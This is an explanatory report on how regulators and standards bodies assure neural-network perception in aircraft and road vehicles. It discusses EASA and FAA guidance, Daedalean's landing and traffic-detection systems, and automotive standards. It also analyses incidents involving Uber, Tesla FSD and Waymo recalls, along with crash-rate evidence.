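Before training begins, the team chooses the network's design, the training software and the measures of success. If the team wants to argue that the training software reliably produces a safe network, it has to qualify the software, which means showing that it can be trusted for this purpose. EASA prefers developers to rely on the software as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished network.

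After training, the team tests the network on independent data. EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new images, a problem the MLEAP project studied. It also asks for evidence that the network withstands noise and adverse conditions. Developers must be able to explain how the network's outputs relate to its inputs. If they cannot explain this fully, EASA expects additional safety measures.

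The second V begins when engineers convert the network to run on aircraft hardware. Suppose its weights lie between −1 and 1, and the aircraft's processor stores each in 8 bits, which allow only 256 values. Rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, could be off by 3.9 in the worst case. If the rounding errors are independent, its typical error is about 0.07. The team has to measure the effect of rounding, because the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful and the typical error assumes independence.

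It does this by running both versions on the same images and comparing the outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that testing the software or the processor separately cannot show whether the network still behaves as it did after training, so engineers have to check this in the integrated system. The last steps are an independent review of the data and training, then tests against the component's requirements, and then tests against the system's requirements. If the developers later change the processor, they must work out which of these steps to repeat, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

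### A landing system taken through the process

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) applies the W-shaped process to a landing system for small aircraft. Daedalean developed the system and wrote the report. The FAA sponsored the year-long study to learn whether the process could satisfy the intent of FAA rules. The system's only external sensor is a forward-looking camera, so it could help a pilot land when GPS is jammed or unavailable. It works by day, in good visibility, on hard-surface runways.

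A first network finds runways in the image, and a tracker follows them. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, a second network measures the runway's geometry in a cropped part of the image. A pose converter turns these measurements into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. The system then calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, as a radio landing system does, and gives an uncertainty with every output.

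An error in the image affects some of these outputs more than others. Suppose the aircraft is 60 m high and 1,000 m from the aiming point. Its approach angle is 3.4 degrees, which is 0.4 degrees above a 3-degree glide slope. If the network makes the whole runway appear 10% too large, the system places the aircraft about 909 m away and 55 m high. The distance is wrong by 91 m, but the angle is still 3.4 degrees. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore analysed separately how measurement errors affect distance, altitude, glide slope and sideways deviation.

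A conventional filter combines successive estimates. How much it helps depends on how long errors last, which the study measured as an autocorrelation time. If single estimates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ estimates has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{n}}$$

where $\tau$ is the autocorrelation time in images, and is 1 if the errors are independent. With a $\sigma$ of 10 m, averaging 50 images reduces the error to 1.4 m if errors are independent, but only to about 4.5 m if $\tau$ is 10. The study compared unfiltered estimates with the outputs of a moving average and a Kalman filter on randomly generated straight and curved approaches.

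The team also tested which parts of the runway image the second network relied on by blurring small squares one at a time and measuring how much the output changed. A separate check rejects images unlike the training data, but the report includes examples of some that it missed.

Daedalean flew the system in a Cessna 182 in Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA researchers present. The two flights included normal landings and deliberate attempts to find the system's limits. The summary lists 18 approaches, but the appendix charts 20. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so in difficult light on the second flight its images were darker than what the people on board saw. A domain defined by what a pilot can see may therefore include conditions in which the camera's images are not good enough.

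Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. This is the developer's own judgement, and the flights were too few to establish a failure rate. Even 18 approaches without a dangerous error would show only that such errors occur in fewer than about 15% of approaches, with 95% confidence.

The hazard analysis considers two uses, assisting a pilot and landing without one. It traces the possible causes of guidance that disappears or is wrong without warning. Balduzzi and colleagues state that the safety analysis was limited in scope. They had the elements of a complete safety assessment but had not carried one out, and the system was still in its design phase. They analysed only a single-camera version, although more cameras could provide redundancy. The FAA published the study with a notice that it was not FAA policy.

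### General rules in Europe, single cases in the United States

EASA began with general guidance. Its concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 02) sets objectives for applicants but describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed. It uses Daedalean's landing system and Boeing's automated taxiing as worked examples. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply these objectives to individual projects through special conditions.

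The guidance sorts applications by the human's role. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human supervision, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. These AI levels are separate from design assurance levels A to E, which depend on how severe the effects of a failure can be. A traffic detector that only alerts the pilot is at AI level 1 but may still need design assurance level C.

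EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which EASA wants to turn into a framework that could eventually cover all of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, a second proposal would fit the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period ended in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

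EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds AI level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the current phase, which includes the rulemaking, from 2024 to 2027.

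The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. It expects developers to use existing procedures wherever they work, and settles new questions in project-specific documents called issue papers. At first, it will approve only networks that stay fixed after installation, and wants to begin with functions whose failure would have little effect.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, by Collins Aerospace, in which a small neural network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and method, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show that the function complies with the rules. The network has design assurance level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. The agreement is a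 useful precedent for the kind of evidence the FAA accepts, but the network does not process images, so the agreement offers little guidance on how to define which camera images are valid inputs.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six properties that developers should turn into requirements for a trained model. The last column gives examples of what each property might mean for a network that estimates the distance to a runway.

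| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the labels in the development data | Average error of 8 m on those images |
| Behaviour | Output inside and outside the operating domain | What the network outputs when no runway is in view |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Average error of 12 m on new approaches |
| Confidence | How good an output is, statistically | A range that contains the true distance 95% of the time |
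| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | 5 m when the image becomes 10% brighter |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Images from every permitted distance and angle |

### Why levels A and B are excluded

EASA will initially accept learned components only at design assurance level C or below, and only if developers trained them on labelled data before installation. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the exclusion of levels A and B to limited operating experience and the lack of accepted assurance methods. EASA intends to revisit the exclusion as methods improve.

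The failure rates allowed at these levels may explain why the line falls between B and C. For large aircraft, a failure that calls for level C is typically allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that calls for level B at most once in ten million. By the rule of three, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need one year without a failure to demonstrate the rate for level C and 100 years for level B. Because networks offer so little traceability, their developers cannot easily substitute other evidence for the missing flight hours.

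If a network alone guided an aircraft to touchdown in fog, one wrong estimate could be fatal, so the network would need level A and EASA would not accept it. The same network might qualify for level C if a pilot who could see the runway used it only as a cross-check. A designer could also pair it with independent equipment, such as a radio landing system, that keeps the aircraft safe when the network is wrong. EASA does not lower a network's level merely because it is part of a larger system, so the safety assessment has to demonstrate this protection.

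Pilots may not catch a system's errors. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who has watched the guidance work on 500 landings may be slow to notice that it is wrong on the next one. An advisory function should therefore be assigned level C only if tests show that pilots catch its errors.

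### A joint standard and its limits

Aircraft makers sell worldwide and want one set of evidence to satisfy both the FAA and EASA. For conventional software, they can follow DO-178C, which both regulators accept. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing an equivalent for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. The draft follows the W-shaped process and leaves the existing software and hardware standards in place.

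The first release covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, and the conference programme *AI/ML and Autonomy in Avionics* gave the same target. It is unclear whether the committee met that target. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the agency's recent guidance and proposals but does not mention the standard. After publication, each regulator would still have to endorse the standard before developers could rely on it for approval.

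EASA and the FAA both have reservations about the draft standard. EASA wants it to be ready in time for its own rulemaking and to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little attention to evaluating the network they install.

### Judging the process or the product

The FAA's point is reasonable, because the same process can produce different networks. Training usually starts from random weights, so if a team trains twice on the same images, one network may fail in glare where the other does not, even though the records of both runs could look equally good. Two programmers can also write different code for the same requirement, but a reviewer can read both versions and find the faulty line.

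Supporters of the process can reply that measurements of the finished network are only as reliable as the data behind them. If the labels place every runway 3 m too far to the left, a network that learns this offset will have a small measured error but guide aircraft to the wrong place. A reviewer who examines how the team prepared the data is much more likely to find this fault, or test images that also appear in the training set, than one who only measures the network.

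The safety case for SMIRK supports both arguments. A complete assurance process had not prevented the clustered misses, and only measurements revealed them. But the written requirement, which that process produced, was needed to show that the limit in the results table was too loose.

The regulators' positions are also closer than the dispute suggests. EASA's objectives include performance on independent data, and one of the FAA's six properties, data completeness, concerns the data rather than the finished network. For levels C and D, it makes sense to require both measurements, to judge whether the network is good enough, and process records, to judge whether the measurements can be trusted. Neither regulator's list includes acceptable limits for expected error or sensitivity. Applicants have to propose limits for their own aircraft, and a weak limit would undermine either approach.

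### What regulators have certified

No learned vision function appears to have been certified for civil aircraft yet. The publicly known candidate furthest along in certification is PilotEye, Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft. AIN (2025) reports that Daedalean is seeking level C from both regulators for PilotEye and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista.

PilotEye alerts the pilot to traffic that does not broadcast its position, such as some gliders. Aerospace Testing International gives its detection range as 2 miles for a Cessna 172 and a few hundred yards for a small drone. Two light aircraft flying straight at each other at 50 m/s each would close a 2-mile gap in about 32 seconds. One aircraft at that speed would reach a drone hovering 300 yards ahead in about five seconds. The system adds to existing traffic warnings, so when it misses an aircraft, the pilot is no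 worse off than without it, provided the pilot still looks out of the window.

Expected approval dates have slipped repeatedly. Daedalean applied in December 2021 and once aimed for level C in 2023 and level B in 2024. Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* reported that EASA's framework would allow a first approval in 2025. In October 2025, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the system had passed two of four audits and that no regulator had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. According to CAPA, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then suggested early 2026 for a traffic detection system.

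That date has also passed without any sign of an approval. EASA's September 2026 paper describes its rules, research and consultations in detail but names no approved system. One may still exist, but both the regulator and the company would have had every reason to announce a first approval.

Regulators have been working out the content of the audits along the way, so the delay does not show that PilotEye failed one. Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026) reports that the company's sale to Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, closed by early January. Destinus plans to use the technology in its civil and military aircraft, which could draw engineers away from a product for private pilots. If PilotEye receives level C, the approval will cover warnings about other aircraft, and the pilot will still have to find the traffic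 and steer clear of it.

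## Standards and experience on the road

Unlike civil aviation, road vehicles have a public record of how systems with learned vision components fail in service. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides over half a million trips a week, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

### Four standards and one missed pedestrian

Road vehicle standards aim for the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that people would judge unacceptable in the given context by society's moral standards. The definition sets no numerical limit, so developers have to propose and defend one. EU rules for automated vehicles give an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, by the rule of three.

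ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, in which electronics or software stop working as designed. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, for hazards that a driver can hardly prevent). A table then gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and 7 gives level A. If a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian on a city street, the hazard rates 3 + 4 + 3, or level D. If the car has a driver who can usually brake in time, controllability falls to 2 and the level to C.

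ISO 21448 covers harm from a function that works as designed but is not good enough. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun, that turn a weakness in the design into dangerous behaviour. They address known conditions by changing the design or the operational design domain, and test to find unknown ones.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both ideas to AI components. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, and Keser and Knoll note that it explicitly calls for monitoring during operation. UL 4600, a US standard, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle.

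Suppose a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The cause determines which standard is most relevant.

| Standard | Why the car missed her | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A memory fault changed one of the network's weights | Memory that corrects its own errors |
| ISO 21448 | Everything worked as designed, but the low sun blinded the camera | A further sensor, or no driving in such light |
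| ISO/PAS 8800 | The training images included too few people in dark clothes | New images, retraining and new tests |
| UL 4600 | The safety case claimed detection at dusk on the basis of tests at noon | Withdraw the claim until tests at dusk support it |

One miss can fall under several of these standards. The gap in the training images is also an insufficiency under ISO 21448, and a safety case that overlooked it is deficient under UL 4600. Still, a developer cannot substitute one standard for another. For level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, but a detector running on hardware that meets this target could still miss one pedestrian in ten.

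### What the law requires

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks them afterwards. No federal standard sets minimum performance for automated driving systems, but a standing order requires companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA.

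Federal standards require a foot control for the brakes and cover mirrors and self-cancelling turn signals, but no federal rule sets the distance at which the cameras on Tesla's Cybercab must detect a pedestrian. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla put the first ones into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day, which it describes in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). According to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), the regulator then demanded sworn answers about how Tesla could certify the car. The dispute is about pedals and mirrors. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, had applied for an exemption from such rules, and NHTSA granted it.

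United Nations Regulation 157 sets a minimum detection range for automated lane keeping systems on motorways and similar roads. It applies in countries that have adopted it, including EU members and the UK but not the United States. A system that drives at up to 60 km/h must detect road users at least 46 m ahead, and an independent technical service tests this. At 60 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react can stop within 46 m by braking at 3.7 m/s². The regulation also requires the system to recognise conditions that shorten its detection range and to respond, for instance by slowing down. It does not limit how often the system may miss a road user.

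The EU has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426. Before a vehicle type can be sold, an authority must examine the manufacturer's safety evidence, carry out tests and approve the type. The vehicle must detect and respond to relevant objects within its operating domain, but the rules set no error rate for perception. The EU's AI Act affects cars only indirectly, through future changes to vehicle approval rules.

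The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. A UN working group approved a draft of a broader regulation in January 2026, with a vote scheduled for that June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service. Like the British and EU rules, it leaves manufacturers to work out how good perception must be for the vehicle to behave safely.

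### The 2018 collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car with a human operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed in its 2019 report what the software had computed. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later.

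| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
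| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and no longer used her earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. At a walking pace of 1.3 m/s, she would have moved more than 3 m sideways between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before the impact. A straight line through her positions during that time would have shown that she was crossing.

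The prediction was wrong even when the class was stable. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it assigned no goal to objects classed as "other". It predicted that pedestrians would cross only near a crosswalk. Herzberg was not near one, so correctly classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough.

When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was about 22 m away and could no longer stop in time. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would still have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph. But Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before acting, because false alarms were causing unnecessary braking. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if doing so could only soften a collision. The operator had been looking at a phone and braked after the impact.

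The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Perception was only one part of the failure. The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the system's classification of her was unstable, the tracking discarded her earlier positions, the prediction did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and the planner delayed its response.

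Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In Uber's own simulation, the revised system began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. A test that scores each image separately would probably have missed the problem, so a team should also count how often the class changes while the system tracks one object, and measure how far the predicted path is from the real one after each change.

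### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies only on cameras. A runtime monitor, which Tesla calls degradation detection, is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating this monitor in October 2024 and summarised its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor did not catch these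 perception failures. A late warning is of little use because a car at 110 km/h travels about 60 m in two seconds.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

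Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these nine cases, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others. In July NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which the calculation would also require (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

The causes of some recent crashes are too uncertain to count them as perception failures. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

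### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar and have no driver to take over. A recall of these cars usually means a software update, which Waymo has often already installed by the time it files the recall report.

Waymo's recall over collisions with gates and chains covered 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA had asked about seven of these collisions, which happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more. Nobody was hurt. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected or responded to the objects, so outsiders cannot tell how many were perception failures. Waymo had installed the final update across its fleet by 26 December 2024, and it filed the recall in May 2025. NHTSA closed its investigation that July.

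The cause of the recall over poles is clearer. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to coincide. The map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road, the perception system gave the pole a low damage score, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. The perception system had therefore detected the pole but underestimated the damage a collision would cause, an error that a standard detection score would not measure. By 6 June, Waymo had updated the software and maps for all 672 vehicles.

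In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on before the children had finished. Waymo explains in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release in August 2025 had changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the system sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way. For the recall, Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

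The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The wrong answer was a failure of human supervision, but the car would not have needed the assistant's answer if it had recognised the signals with confidence.

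In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school bus remedy had worked, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Another recall in 2026 shows that the right remedy depends on whether perception or planning failed. On a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph, a Waymo car detected the water but only slowed down before driving in, so better cameras would not have helped. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company first restricted where and when its 3,791 cars could drive, and in May it was still developing a final remedy.

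The recall over freeway construction zones involved both kinds of failure. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the system may have failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The company updated its cars in June and resumed freeway driving. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to the Albanian news site Albeu (2026).

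Errors in a fleet are not independent. Every car runs the same software, so a situation that causes an error in one car is likely to cause the same error in the others, as happened with seven cars on one day.

### What crash rates show

Waymo has driven far enough to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, a team mostly from Waymo, published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles through January of that year. They matched the human-driven vehicles by vehicle type, kind of road and location. Waymo cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

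In a second comparison, based on insurance claims, researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found in 2024 that driverless cars had two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have caused about 26, so this is a 92% reduction. If crashes occur independently, two observed claims are compatible with a long-term average of 0.24 to 7.2 over that distance. The true reduction could therefore be from 72% to 99%, even if the figure of 26 is exact.

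Waymo's newer data cover 170 million miles. The Los Angeles Times reports the company's result as 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, but gives no confidence limits or details of the comparison group. Waymo took part in all three comparisons, though outsiders can check much of the work because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA. Together, the results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate, but weak evidence about deaths, since even 170 million miles falls short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet without a fatal crash.

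The crash rates are also weak evidence about the current version of any component. Waymo's total grew by about 113 million miles between January 2025 and May 2026, or at least 7 million a month. The release that caused the school bus violations was in wide use for about two months, or roughly 14 million miles. At the rate in the insurance study, a fleet would have about one injury claim over that distance. If a release doubled the risk, the fleet would have about two, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The school bus defect caused no collisions, so it would not have appeared in the crash rate.

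A crash rate can also stay stable while perception changes. If a new detector misses more pedestrians but a new planner drives more cautiously, the two effects may cancel out. If the company later makes the planner less cautious, the detector's misses will be more likely to cause crashes. Crash rates therefore cannot replace separate tests of each new detector.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

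Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. In remarks quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Elon Musk justified this by saying that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. There are also practical arguments for using cameras alone. Any automated car needs them to read signs and traffic lights, and further sensors cost money. When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can cause a collision or needless braking.

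Supporters of using several sensors reply that radar and lidar measure distance directly and fail for different reasons. Radar works well in fog and glare. Lidar provides its own light, so it works in the dark, but fog scatters that light, so Jalopnik overstates lidar's reliability in claiming that poor visibility has little effect on it. The comparison with human eyes is also weaker than it sounds, because people crash in fog too, and careful drivers slow down when they cannot see far.

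The crash investigations support part of each case. The nine Tesla crashes are good evidence that this camera system and its monitor were inadequate in glare and dust. They do not prove that radar would have prevented the crashes, although radar would have given the software information that glare does not affect. In Tempe, the radar detected Herzberg first, but the car still hit her. Waymo's cars have three kinds of sensor and have still hit gates and a pole. Extra sensors reduce missed detections, especially when the sensors do not fail for the same reasons, but they do not correct a bad prediction or a wrong priority.

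A fair comparison would test the same car with and without radar in the same fog. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for any such comparisons from before and after the 2021 change, and for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also demands all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

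Detection distances would make the dispute more concrete, because they determine a safe speed. Suppose a car's cameras detect a stopped vehicle in fog from 60 m away, and the car takes one second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s². It can stop in time from 77 km/h. If thicker fog cuts the detection distance to 30 m, the safe speed drops to 50 km/h. A car with only cameras can therefore drive safely in fog if it correctly estimates how far they can see and slows down accordingly. A radar that detects the stopped vehicle from farther away would allow a higher speed, and would give some protection if the car overestimated the cameras' range.
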